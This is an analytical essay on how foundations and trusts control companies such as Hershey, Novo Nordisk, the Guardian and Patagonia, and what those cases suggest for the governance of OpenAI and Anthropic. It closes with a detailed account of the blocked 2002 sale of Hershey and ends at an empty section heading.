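# Board reforms at foundation-controlled companies and charitable trusts, and what they teach AI developers

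## How a foundation or trust controls a company

In a foundation-controlled company, a foundation, trust or charity, rather than private investors, chooses the directors. The foundation or trust has no owners and exists to serve a purpose fixed in its founding document, such as educating poor children or keeping a newspaper independent. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) list twenty such companies around the world in *Enterprise Foundations*, including Hershey, the Guardian, Rolex, Robert Bosch, Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. The arrangement is most common in Denmark, where the owner is usually called an industrial foundation or enterprise foundation. By their estimate, such companies make up about half the value of the Danish stock market.

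Foundation control of companies is rare in the United States. A 1969 tax law prevents a private foundation (roughly, a charity that gets its money from one donor or a few) from holding more than 20 per cent of a business's voting shares. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) name Hershey as a prominent example of foundation control that survived the law. Charities with a different tax status face far fewer limits, and one of them controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

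The controlling body is a foundation, trust or charity with the power to appoint a company's directors. The operating company is the business it controls, such as a chocolate maker, a newspaper publisher or a drug company.

### Two boards

The foundation and the company each have their own board. The company board hires the chief executive, approves strategy and supervises the accounts, as any board of directors would. The foundation board (a board of trustees, if the controlling body is a trust) is responsible for the foundation's purpose. It decides which grants to make, votes the foundation's shares in the company, and manages the foundation's other assets. Its members owe their legal duty to the foundation and the goals in its charter (Thomsen, 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*).

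Foundation boards vary considerably in how involved they are in the business. According to Thomsen, a board at a minimum appoints the company's directors, in co-operation with any minority investors, and ratifies major acquisitions and issues of new shares. It typically also wants to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive, and expects regular briefings on the company's finances. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* makes such involvement part of its definition of control, which a nonprofit has when it exerts decisive influence over a company's operations, whether through a majority of the votes, a right to appoint directors or some other means.

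The same people may sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. In some Danish cases the two boards overlap completely, and in others not at all. At Hershey they overlap partly. Three of the company's eleven directors, including the chair, also sit on the board of the Hershey Trust Company, the controlling body, according to Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). The school that the trust supports has its own governing body, which must approve how the trust company votes the trust's shares.

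The legal form of the controlling body matters less than one might expect, because under either form a small group of people casts the owner's votes without owning the company for their own benefit. A Danish foundation is a legal person with its own charter and accounts. The Center for Corporate Governance's *FAQ* likens it to an irrevocable trust in English and American law. A traditional trust is not a legal person, so its trustees hold the property themselves. *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008), for example, reported that nine trustees together held all the shares in the Guardian's parent company.

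### Votes and profits

An ordinary share gives its holder a portion of the profits and a vote at the shareholders' meeting, which elects the directors. A controlling body that owns every share, as the Scott Trust does at the Guardian, has all the votes and all the profits. If the company sells ordinary shares to raise money from outside investors, the controlling body gives up some of both. To keep the foundation in control, companies commonly issue two classes of share, one with more votes per share than the other. The foundation keeps the high-vote shares and the public buys the rest.

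Hershey's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its common shares carry one. The trust company holds nearly all of the Class B shares and few of the common shares, so it has 28.0 per cent of all the shares but 79.0 per cent of the votes, by Hershey's count of March 2026. Class B shares also earn a lower dividend. In April, Hershey (2026) declared $1.452 for each common share and $1.320 for each Class B share, so the trust company receives about 26 per cent of that payment, based on the March share counts.

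The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk divides shares and votes in almost the same proportions. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which has 28.1 per cent of the shares and 77.3 per cent of the votes. Here too, one class of shares carries ten times as many votes as the other, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*.

A foundation that holds all of a company's ten-vote shares, and no other shares, has a majority of the votes once it owns more than one eleventh of the company's shares, or about 9 per cent. If *f* is its fraction of all the shares, it casts 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* that outsiders cast, and 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f* when *f* exceeds one eleventh. Hershey's certificate of incorporation sets a higher floor. If the trust's holding drops below 15 per cent of all the shares, or if it no longer has more than half of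 the Class B shares, every Class B share converts to a common share and loses its extra votes.

Other clauses protect the majority. Hershey needs the trust company's agreement to issue new common shares that would end the trust's majority. At Novo Nordisk, the restrictions bind the foundation as well as the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles require it to keep a controlling interest and, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, rule out any sale of the high-vote shares. Thomsen reports, however, that institutional investors had for some decades refused to buy new two-class share issues, which brought such issues to a halt.

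One body can control a company's votes while another receives all its profits. At Patagonia, the American clothing company, a trust directs the business while a separate nonprofit receives the income and spends it on environmental causes. Eldar and Ørberg attribute this split to tax. The size of a controlling body's stake is therefore a poor guide to its power, so its votes and appointment rights have to be checked separately.

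### The rule against distributing profits

A controlling body may receive dividends like any other shareholder, but the non-distribution rule bars it from passing them on to the people who run it. This rule defines a nonprofit in economic terms, an idea the legal scholar Henry Hansmann introduced in 1980. A nonprofit may still make a profit and pay its directors and staff for their work, but it must use what is left over for its purpose or keep it in the organisation.

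The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical of Denmark, requires the foundation first to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies, and then to support cultural, social, scientific and other charitable causes out of its profits. A foundation's board usually decides how much goes to charity. Board members receive fixed fees, which Danish law limits to what is normal for the work, and no share options. Where the operating company is listed, foundation directors earn about a third as much as directors of listed companies.

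The standard justification for barring a charity's managers from keeping its surplus is that donors cannot check how their money is used. A donor to a famine charity never sees the meals, and managers who could keep the savings would have a reason to serve fewer of them. Barring them from doing so removes most of that motive. Customers of a brewery or a shipping line can check what they are paying for, so they do not need this protection. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that in an industrial foundation the founder needs protection, because he or she hands over the company at the end of a career and will not be there to see what becomes of it.

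The non-distribution rule binds only the controlling foundation or trust. The operating company may still pay dividends to outside investors and reward its managers with shares, so the foundation board has to deal every year with people who have a profit motive.

Under American law, a public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit stated in its charter. Unlike a nonprofit, it has owners and can distribute profits to them. Jones argues in *Enterprise Foundations* that shareholders probably have no grounds to sue if the directors give up profit for the stated benefit, since they accepted that possibility when they bought the shares. But the directors decide how to strike the balance, so much depends on who appoints them. In a public benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders and no controlling body, investors choose the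 directors.

### A board that nobody else elects

The founder of a foundation chooses its first board. After that, the board usually fills its own vacancies, which makes it self-perpetuating. Danish law distinguishes foundations from associations, which have members who can vote for a board. A foundation has no members or shareholders, so unless its charter gives the task to somebody outside, only the sitting directors are left to appoint new ones.

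Founders have generally wanted foundation boards to choose their own members. If the founder's heirs chose the board, the family would control the company, and if investors chose it, the company would be much like any other. According to a document in Discover Leveson, the Scotts handed their fortune to a trust so that the Guardian would survive, stay independent and keep to its values as a newspaper. There are exceptions to self-appointment. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, and some charters reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder.

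This arrangement lacks the usual ways of correcting a bad board. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote the directors out, but a foundation has no shareholders. Outside shareholders in the operating company do have votes, and at Hershey some questions go to a separate vote of the common shares, in which the trust company has only 1.42 per cent of the votes. But when the two classes of shares vote together, outside shareholders lose whenever the trust company opposes them.

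Hostile takeovers also fail when a foundation holds most of the votes. In a hostile takeover, a buyer bypasses the managers, offers shareholders a good price and replaces the board, and this threat is supposed to keep directors attentive. A buyer who acquired every Novo Nordisk share the foundation doesn't own would have 71.9 per cent of the company but only 22.7 per cent of the votes, too few to replace the board. Unhappy investors can still sell, and the share price may fall, but that is only a mild threat to a foundation that never intends to sell its own shares.

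Directors' fees are fixed, so pay does not reward them for doing the job well. Ambition is probably not much of an incentive either. The average Danish foundation director is 64, nearly ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies, and Hansmann and Thomsen infer that few of them are working towards a better position. Private citizens generally have no right to sue over mismanagement, which leaves enforcement to the state. A Danish regulator or the attorney general of an American state (its chief law officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf) can act against a controlling body, but the Danish regulator can only enforce the law and cannot intervene over poor business judgement.

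Economists call the result an agency problem. An agent makes decisions that affect someone else, the principal, and the two want slightly different things. In an ordinary company, the directors are agents of the shareholders, who can challenge them. Hardly anyone can challenge a foundation's board, because the founder is usually dead and the schoolchildren or readers the foundation is meant to serve have no vote.

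Directors may become passive or steer business towards themselves, both of which Thomsen and Kavadis treat as latent risks of self-appointed boards. They may also come to see the company as its managers do and approve whatever the managers propose. Or they may, in good faith, gradually move the foundation or its company away from the stated purpose, which the literature calls mission drift. The people responsible bear no loss in any of these cases.

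The founder wanted this insulation, so it is not simply a defect. If outsiders could easily remove a foundation's board, they could also capture it, and the founder's purpose would be lost. Any repair has to give someone the power to correct the board, and with it some of the control that the founder meant to keep from others.

### Four older cases and two AI developers

The Hershey Trust Company controls The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, as trustee for the Milton Hershey School. Milton and Catherine Hershey set up the trust in 1909 to support the school, which cares for and educates disadvantaged children. The trust has held a majority of the company's votes for about a century.

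The Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit, created Mozilla Corporation in 2005 and owns all of it. The corporation makes the Firefox web browser. The foundation's purpose is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone.

The Scott Trust dates from 1936 and became a limited company in 2008, according to the European Press Prize's *The Scott Trust*. It is the sole shareholder of Guardian Media Group. In The Scott Trust's *A stabilising force in a fractured world* (2026), its chair describes its purpose as securing the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity.

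Denmark has many companies controlled by industrial foundations. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882, according to Hansmann and Thomsen. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, in its present form since 1989, aims both to give its companies a stable base and to support scientific and humanitarian work.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have similar arrangements, and both operating companies are public benefit corporations. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints and removes the company's directors but owns only about 26 per cent of it, according to a Financial Times article that Jones quotes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board. As at Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the power to choose directors is out of proportion to any claim on the profits, and investors do not choose the people who hold that power. OpenAI's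 board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days.

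## Companies that fund a mission and companies that are the mission

A charity that wants an income can buy shares in hundreds of companies and leave others to run them, and American foundations have a duty of prudence that pushes them to do so. A foundation that keeps control of a single brewery or drug company takes on more risk and more work. Eldar and Ørberg find two reasons to do this, which correspond to two kinds of company. An income-generating company earns money that its controlling body spends on a charitable purpose elsewhere, while a socially oriented company serves the charitable purpose through its own business.

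### Control for the sake of income

Carlsberg sells beer, and the Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research. Eldar and Ørberg argue that control is useful to such a foundation because it brings a say over dividends. A charity with a diversified portfolio has no such say. In a recession its dividends fall, donations tend to decline, and any shares it sells fetch low prices. A foundation that controls a brewery can still draw money from it as long as people keep buying beer.

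The companies in this group mostly sell things people buy even in bad years. Some are consumer brands, such as Carlsberg, IKEA and Rolex, and others make patented drugs. Novo Nordisk's market value fell substantially in 2024, but its profit rose by 21 per cent. The Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $0.8 billion that year from the company and its other investments.

A foundation that controls a company is protected against a general fall in the market but exposed to the failure of that one company. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of the drug company Wellcome plc. Its trustees struggled to pay steady grants while the company needed money to do research and compete internationally. They sold their last shares to Glaxo in 1995, and a diversified portfolio now funds the trust.

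The Novo Nordisk Foundation faced a similar choice in the 1990s and 2000s, when drug companies were merging and Novo Nordisk was losing ground to rivals. The foundation refused to give up control, and the company went on developing GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic, after Roche and Eli Lilly had dropped similar projects. Eldar and Ørberg count this as a success for foundation control. But the drugs could have failed, and a list of thriving foundation-controlled companies would leave out any that were lost on such bets.

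### Control for the sake of the work

Greyston Bakery, an American company, hires people without interviews or background checks, so that someone who has been in prison or out of work for years can get a job. An owner interested only in profit would have little reason to keep this up. The Greyston Foundation owns the whole bakery, so it can make sure the policy continues. Eldar and Ørberg call this kind of control a commitment device, an arrangement that holds a company to a promise after keeping it becomes expensive.

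The controlling body doesn't need to receive any money for this to work. At Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends to social and environmental projects, investors hold depository receipts while a foundation keeps the voting rights.

Greyston benefits identifiable people. Other socially oriented companies provide public goods, which benefit everyone and are hard to charge for. Eldar and Ørberg's examples include environmental standards, ethical standards in journalism and the responsible development of AI.

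Many charities do such work themselves. Eldar and Ørberg give two reasons for setting up a company instead. A charity that runs a large commercial business may lose its tax exemption, and a charity cannot sell shares. The second reason mattered most at OpenAI, because advanced AI costs far more than donors could be expected to give. The company existed largely to raise money from investors, whom Eldar and Ørberg also see as the main threat to its purpose.

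### Two forms of mission drift

In the income-generating model, the controlling body is the one likely to drift from the charitable purpose. Its board may become absorbed in building the business and neglect the charity, or the company may keep its earnings when the charity needs them. A Danish government survey found that 64.4 per cent of the country's industrial foundations paid out nothing in 1982. In a later case, a foundation owned all the shares in its company, but only 6 per cent of the company's surplus left the business, and half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company's investments and its own donations made up the difference, but the regulator disagreed. Eldar and Ørberg think payout rules have since dealt with most of this problem in the countries where such foundations are common.

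In the socially oriented model, the company itself may drift from its mission. A lender set up to serve poor borrowers can lend to richer ones, and a fair-trade company can buy its coffee from farmers who were already doing well. Either company may keep receiving money from its parent's donors, and customers may keep paying extra for its products. This drift is profitable, and outsiders may not notice it.

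Anyone with access to the accounts can check whether a school received its money, and a certifier can count the people a bakery has hired. But there is no agreed measure of whether a company has developed AI for the benefit of humanity, and Eldar and Ørberg doubt that certification would work for public goods. They would require the controlling body to disclose how the company pursues its purpose and have a regulator judge the disclosure, though they admit the regulator's judgement would be imperfect.

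### Why investors worry Eldar and Ørberg more than donors

Eldar and Ørberg think American tax law is mistaken to treat a charity's dependence on a major donor as the main danger. A donor with no shares in the company has already given the money away and usually wants the charity to spend it as promised. Such a donor may also know the business well and be useful on the foundation board. The danger arises when the donor also owns part of the company, because the donor then gains if the charity puts the share price first. The same is true of a founder, so Eldar and Ørberg's test is whether a person has a financial stake in the company.

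The harm an outside investor can do depends on the kind of company. At an income-generating company, the investor and the foundation both want profits, though they may disagree about when to take them. At a socially oriented company, they disagree about the aim, because money spent on its social purpose reduces the investor's return.

An investor can prevail without a majority of the votes. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit held the votes, while Microsoft had a right to 49 per cent of the company's profits. According to Eldar and Ørberg's *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because it objected to his commercial strategy, and reinstated him after Microsoft intervened. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for capital and business, and Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's employees for a competing venture. Eldar and Ørberg argue that an investor with that much leverage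 can leave formal control with little practical effect.

Most of their evidence comes from this episode, which is less clear than they sometimes suggest. They write in one passage that Microsoft imposed its strategy through Altman, but in another that it "arguably" put pressure on the company. Microsoft's ability to hire OpenAI's staff also depended on whether the staff would leave. OpenAI could issue profit-sharing interests to employees as well as investors, so some of the financial pressure may have come from inside the company.

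Eldar and Ørberg want the law to keep people with a financial stake in the company off the foundation board, and to make controlling bodies disclose who the outside investors are. They report that no country explicitly requires either. They acknowledge that a rule about board members would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose board was formally independent of Microsoft.

### Where the cases fall

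Hershey is an income-generating company. Its trust exists to support a school, and Eldar and Ørberg record no social mission for the chocolate business. They classify Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Maersk the same way.

Wellcome's trustees could sell their drug company and go on funding medical research, but the Scott Trust exists to keep the Guardian independent, so it could not sell the newspaper and still do its job. By Eldar and Ørberg's definition, the Guardian is a socially oriented company because its journalism is the benefit the trust was set up to protect, though they do not classify it themselves.

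Danish foundations fit this distinction less neatly. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter requires it to keep control of the brewery, and the Hempel Foundation's charter puts the Hempel companies ahead of charity. Philea's *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026), which Ørberg wrote with Anne Sanders and Steen Thomsen, describes a proposed European model law that would recognise responsible ownership of a business as a purpose in its own right. A foundation with that purpose values the company for more than its dividends, even if the company's products and methods are ordinary. Most Danish cases still belong in the income-generating category, because the charitable work happens outside the company.

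Mozilla is harder to place. Eldar and Ørberg list it only as a socially oriented company, but it is better described as a mixture of a socially oriented and an income-generating company, in which the browser's own purpose comes first. Firefox serves the foundation's purpose directly if it helps to keep the internet open. According to their entry for Mozilla, though, the profits also go towards the foundation's mission, which includes campaigning for privacy. If people stopped using Firefox for its openness and it still made money, the corporation would become an income-generating company without any change to its documents.

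Eldar and Ørberg put Patagonia in both groups. The trust that directs the business has to keep its clothing production environmentally sustainable, while 98 per cent of the profits go to a separate nonprofit. If Patagonia pays more for organic cotton, less is left for the nonprofit. The trust decides how to balance the two, and American law sets no minimum that the company must pass on. A company can therefore fund one mission and carry out another through its business, but somebody has to choose between them when they compete for the same money.

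OpenAI was a socially oriented company until its 2025 restructuring, which Eldar and Ørberg say appears to have moved it towards the income-generating model. Its foundation now has a large stake in the profits and plans to spend money on causes such as disease research. In a later article, which Copenhagen Business School summarises, they compare OpenAI's new structure to the European foundations and call Anthropic's more mission-centred. But a company that earns money for a charity can still have a purpose of its own, as Patagonia does. On paper, OpenAI is probably closer to Patagonia than to Carlsberg, although Patagonia has no outside investors.

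| Operating company | Kind | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| The Hershey Company | Income-generating | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg | Income-generating | Yes |
| The Guardian's parent company | Socially oriented | No |
| Mozilla Corporation | Mostly socially oriented | No |
| Patagonia | Both | No |
| OpenAI before 2025 | Socially oriented | Yes |
| OpenAI since 2025 | Moving towards income-generating | Yes |
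| Anthropic | Socially oriented | Yes |

Unlike the four older cases, a few smaller companies have both a social purpose of their own and outside investors. One is Better Society Capital, a British company that finances charities and social enterprises. Its shareholders include several large banks, but a trust controls it with 80 per cent of the votes, and the company may pay out no more than half of its cumulative profits after tax.

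### The view that control makes any company purposeful

Some scholars reject a sharp division between the two kinds of company. The economist Colin Mayer regards industrial foundations in general as examples of "problem-solving capitalism", in which companies make money by dealing with society's problems. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a purpose can fill much of the role that shareholders have in other companies. They put Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Patagonia, OpenAI and Anthropic in a single category.

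Hwang and Lund's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), explains how this might work. Employees who believe in the purpose work harder and need less pay in shares. They and other stakeholders can also hold managers to the purpose if it is clear and specific. Protection from takeovers lets managers stick to their plans, although Hwang and Lund accept that it can also make a company inefficient.

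Hwang and Lund developed their theory partly in reply to Hansmann's view that nonprofits reassure people who cannot check what they are paying for. They point out that nonprofits control Carlsberg and IKEA, even though anyone can judge a beer or a bookcase. Eldar and Ørberg answer that the reassurance is meant for people who care how the foundation spends its money. They also see no clear sign that IKEA and Carlsberg have stricter environmental or labour standards than Target and Heineken.

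The best evidence against Eldar and Ørberg comes from David Schröder and Steen Thomsen. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Research*, they compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of listed companies from 2003 to 2020. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher than conventional ones and kept up their ESG efforts during the 2008 financial crisis. Thomsen concludes that foundation ownership builds a social purpose into a company, but adds that it depends on able board members and is "no panacea".

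Eldar and Ørberg reply in *Response* that the main sample had only 69 foundation-owned companies, which may have been better run than the comparison companies. Their average score was about 57, well below the 75 or more typical of the leaders, and ESG ratings are a crude measure of social benefit. A company that plans to pay a foundation for decades also has financial reasons to behave responsibly. When Novo Nordisk's results disappointed in 2025, its foundation reportedly hastened the chief executive's departure because it was worried about competition and profits.

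Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Eldar and Ørberg's comparison of working conditions relies on employee reviews of four companies, which is weaker evidence than the study they criticise. Thomsen holds a professorship named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and Thomsen (2026) acknowledges funding from that foundation and from a project whose sponsors include the Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations. The ratings may still be right, but the foundations he studies have an interest in the result. High ratings at profitable companies cannot show that a foundation knowingly accepted lower profits so that its company could do more good, so a better test would be to look for cases in which this happened.

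### The argument from precedent

Comparisons between AI developers and older companies have already entered public debate. Jones discusses a Financial Times article that retells the story of the Hershey trust and speculates cautiously about OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Anyone who wants to borrow a repair from an older company needs an argument with three premises:

1. AI developers share the relevant structure with the older companies.
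2. The repairs worked where people made them.
3. Whatever made the repairs work is also present at AI developers.

If all three are true, there is good reason to expect the same repairs to work at an AI developer.

Hershey, Novo Nordisk, OpenAI and Anthropic all separate the power to choose directors from the right to profits. On Hwang and Lund's view, a purpose also guides all four companies, but on Eldar and Ørberg's view they share only the voting arrangements. Hershey's outside shareholders and its controlling trust both want the company to make money, so reforms at Hershey have never had to withstand investors who would gain if the controlling body gave up its purpose.

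The Hershey and Danish cases remain relevant to AI developers because some problems arise under either kind of control. A foundation board can be too close to the managers, for example, or pay its members too much. The cases are much weaker evidence about how to hold a company to a costly purpose. The Guardian and Mozilla are better evidence here, but neither has outside shareholders pushing against its purpose.

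It is also hard to show that a reform worked. A company may do well afterward because it has a valuable patent or a popular brand, and foundations that failed or sold their companies drop out of the comparison. A reform at an income-generating company may count as a success because more money reached the charity, which is little evidence of whether a reformed board would delay a profitable but unsafe product.

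Each reform may have worked because of conditions that an AI developer lacks, so those conditions have to be checked case by case. A rule that succeeded because a regulator enforced it needs a capable regulator overseeing the AI developer too. A foundation may have been able to refuse to sell only because its company could pay for its own growth.

If OpenAI has moved towards the income-generating model, Hershey and the Danish foundations are closer precedents for it than they were before 2025. Their experience is mainly relevant to whether OpenAI's foundation receives its share of the profits and spends it well, and much less relevant to how the company should develop AI.

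## Who may sell control: the blocked Hershey sale of 2002

On 25 July 2002 the Hershey Trust Company confirmed that it wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate maker, then called Hershey Foods. It dropped the plan less than two months later, after the town of Hershey, the company's workers and Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale. The trust company's directors, usually called the trustees, thought they had a duty to sell, while their opponents thought the trustees also had duties to the town.

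### Why the trustees wanted to sell

American trustees generally have a duty to diversify, or spread a trust's money over many investments. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, explain the reason with an example. Suppose ten companies in unrelated industries have the same expected return, and each company's returns have variance *s*² (a measure of how widely they scatter). A trust that puts a tenth of its money into each company has the same expected return as one that puts everything into a single company, but the variance of its portfolio is 10 × (1/10)² × *s*², or a tenth of *s*². The trust with a single company therefore takes much more risk for no extra expected return.

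In 2002 the Hershey trust was worth about $5.8 billion, and 57 per cent of that was Hershey stock. Its investment adviser later testified that the portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's. The trustees had watched Enron and WorldCom collapse, and in December 2001 the attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify. The trust company said it was exploring a sale to meet its responsibilities to "diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (quoted in Education Week, 2002).

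The trustees had some latitude over whether to keep the company. When Pennsylvania adopted the modern rules on trust investment in 1999, it exempted existing trusts from the explicit duty to diversify. Their trustees still had to invest prudently, which in Klick and Sitkoff's view usually requires diversification. The Hersheys' deed gave the trustees full power over investments and did not require them to keep the company.

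The trustees could have reduced their holding without selling the whole business. They rejected a plan for Hershey to buy back some of the trust's shares at a premium, and the company's chief executive, Richard Lenny, said he had offered them other ways to diversify. Instead they told the company to look for a buyer. Buyers often pay a premium for control, which the trust would not have received by selling its shares gradually on the stock market.

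### The campaign and the injunction

Lenny had tears in his eyes when he told employees the news. The school's alumni association, which had already accused the trustees of conflicts of interest, asked the attorney general, Mike Fisher, to remove the trust's leaders. Six former trustees publicly opposed the sale, including Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Residents held a rally and put up signs, one of which called "Hershey Trust" an oxymoron.

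Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor that autumn. Both he and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, publicly opposed the sale. On 6 August Fisher met some of the trustees and urged them to diversify in another way. They considered his proposals for a day and decided to continue with the sale. He then asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that oversees trusts, to make any sale subject to its approval. On 23 August he asked for an injunction to stop the trustees from agreeing to a sale in the meantime.

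Zimmerman was Fisher's main witness at the hearing on 3 September. He predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient factories, probably starting with the main Hershey plant, which was nearly a hundred years old. Jack Stover, a lawyer for the trust company and the school, replied that the attorney general had no authority to ask for the injunction, according to the Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale*.

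Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day. It barred the trust from any agreement that "would or could commit" it to a sale, according to the appeal court's opinion, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). Morgan found that a sale would probably lead to job losses and harm the community. He also noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's running costs, and concluded that the sale appeared "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust". The trustees appealed, and legal experts told newspapers that the trustees would probably win.

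### The bids, the vote and the new law

The trustees received the bids while they waited for the appeal court to rule. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. Hershey's shares had closed at $62.50 the day before news of the possible sale broke.

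On 17 September the seventeen trustees met at a hotel in Valley Forge. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. William Wrigley spoke to them about his commitment to the Hershey community. After ten hours, they voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one. It considered only whether Morgan had any reasonable grounds for his order, so it did not decide whether the trustees were entitled to sell. In October Morgan lifted the injunction but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control.

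Morgan also criticised the trust's board as too large and too distant from the charity it served. In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave. Their four replacements all came from central Pennsylvania. The new board was smaller and closer to the school, but it had lost all seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale despite local opposition.

Fisher's office began drafting a new law in August, and Pennsylvania enacted it on 6 November 2002. It requires the trustees of a charitable trust to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they hold. Trustees who received control of a listed company from the trust's founder must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling it. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary,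 either to keep the company viable and prevent a large loss to the trust, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

A sale does not pass this test just by making the charity richer. Morgan had already found that the school could cover its expenses without selling, so the 2002 sale would probably have failed it.

### What the share price showed

Hershey's shares rose by a quarter on the day the trustees' plan to sell became public and fell by more than a tenth when they dropped it. The law professors Klick and Sitkoff estimated how much of each change was due to the news, using an event study, which compares a share's movement on a particular day with the movement expected from the rest of the market.

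They first measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 100 trading days before the announcement. This gave them a formula:

expected Hershey return = *a* + *b* × market return

The constants *a* and *b* describe how Hershey's stock return usually relates to the market's return. The abnormal return is Hershey's actual return minus the return expected from the market's return.

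| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Plan to sell | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Plan abandoned | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding. Before the announcement, Hershey's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2 per cent, and the jump on 25 July was about 21 times that.

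The method assumes that share prices quickly absorb public news and that the company's relationship with the market is stable over a short period. It works best with many companies, because their random movements tend to cancel out. Klick and Sitkoff had only one, so they repeated the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days. The movements on 25 July and 18 September were still far outside the normal range, but the evidence for the injunction's effect became weak. Three of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on 25 July, and allowing for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return that day to 22.6 per cent, which is still very large.

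Investors valued Hershey at about $2.2 billion more when they expected a sale, and the trust's share of this gain was about $700 million. Klick and Sitkoff give higher figures, $2.7 billion for the gain and about $850 million, or 15 per cent of the trust's wealth, for its share. Their figures are too high because they multiplied 25.5 per cent by Hershey's market value after the share price jumped, $10.7 billion, instead of its value before, about $8.5 billion.

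Even the lower figure is a large sum for a charity to forgo, but it isn't clear what it measures. Klick and Sitkoff attribute the gap to agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage money for others and have little reason to do it well. They argue that good trustees would already have used their votes to make the company more profitable, so news of a sale would not have raised the price. But investors may have expected a buyer to overpay, or to save money by merging Hershey with its own business. Klick and Sitkoff accept that they cannot separate these explanations, but reply that the trust was missing out in every case, because it could have sold to such a buyer earlier.

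That reply works if the trustees' job was to get the most money for the school. It does not show that the trustees had managed the company badly, since shareholders in a well-run company can also gain from a takeover.

Klick and Sitkoff's claim that society lost $2.7 billion is harder still to show. Share prices reflect what investors expect to receive. If a buyer raises profits by closing a factory, some of the shareholders' gain comes from workers' losses, which an event study doesn't count. Klick and Sitkoff partly address this by dividing the trust's loss among the residents of Hershey, who were supposed to benefit. It comes to about $67,000 each on their figures, or about $55,000 on the corrected ones. They doubt that keeping the company was worth that much to the town, but they had no measure of its value.

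### The school and the town

The trustees' best argument rested on the deed, which requires the trust's income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school and gives them no responsibility for the town's economy or the company's workers. They argued that a charitable trust benefits the public by achieving its purpose. On this view, Hershey's residents have no more claim on the trust's investments than the neighbours of any other company whose shares it might hold.

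Fisher's office argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not run this one in a way that injured the public. That principle is too broad, because almost any large investment decision hurts somebody, and a charity that had to avoid all such harm could hardly manage its money.

The founder's wishes gave the opponents a better argument. Milton Hershey built the town along with the factory, and his deed gave orphans from the surrounding counties priority in admission to the school. August Memmi, a township supervisor, later told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that the town would lose its identity without the company. But the deed also allowed the school to take orphans from anywhere in the country. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once and always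 meant his wealth to go first to the orphans. The Roundtable thinks a trustee could reasonably have voted either way, though it condemns how the attorney general and the courts handled the case.

More money would not necessarily have helped more children. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown enormously. Judge Morgan ruled in 1999 that the Hersheys mainly intended to care for as many children as the income would permit. In 2002 he cited the trust's surplus as a reason not to sell, but by the reasoning of his 1999 ruling, a surplus was a reason to admit more children. The trustees' financial case would have been more persuasive if they had planned to spend the proceeds on new places.

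Blocking the sale did not secure the town's jobs either. In 2007 the company announced that it would cut 1,500 jobs, about 12 per cent of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Nobody can know whether Wrigley would have cut more jobs, or cut them sooner. Klick and Sitkoff suggest that the trust could have helped the town more efficiently by selling the company and giving the town the whole gain. But they also read the deed as giving the trustees no power to make such a gift.

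### Whose interest Fisher defended

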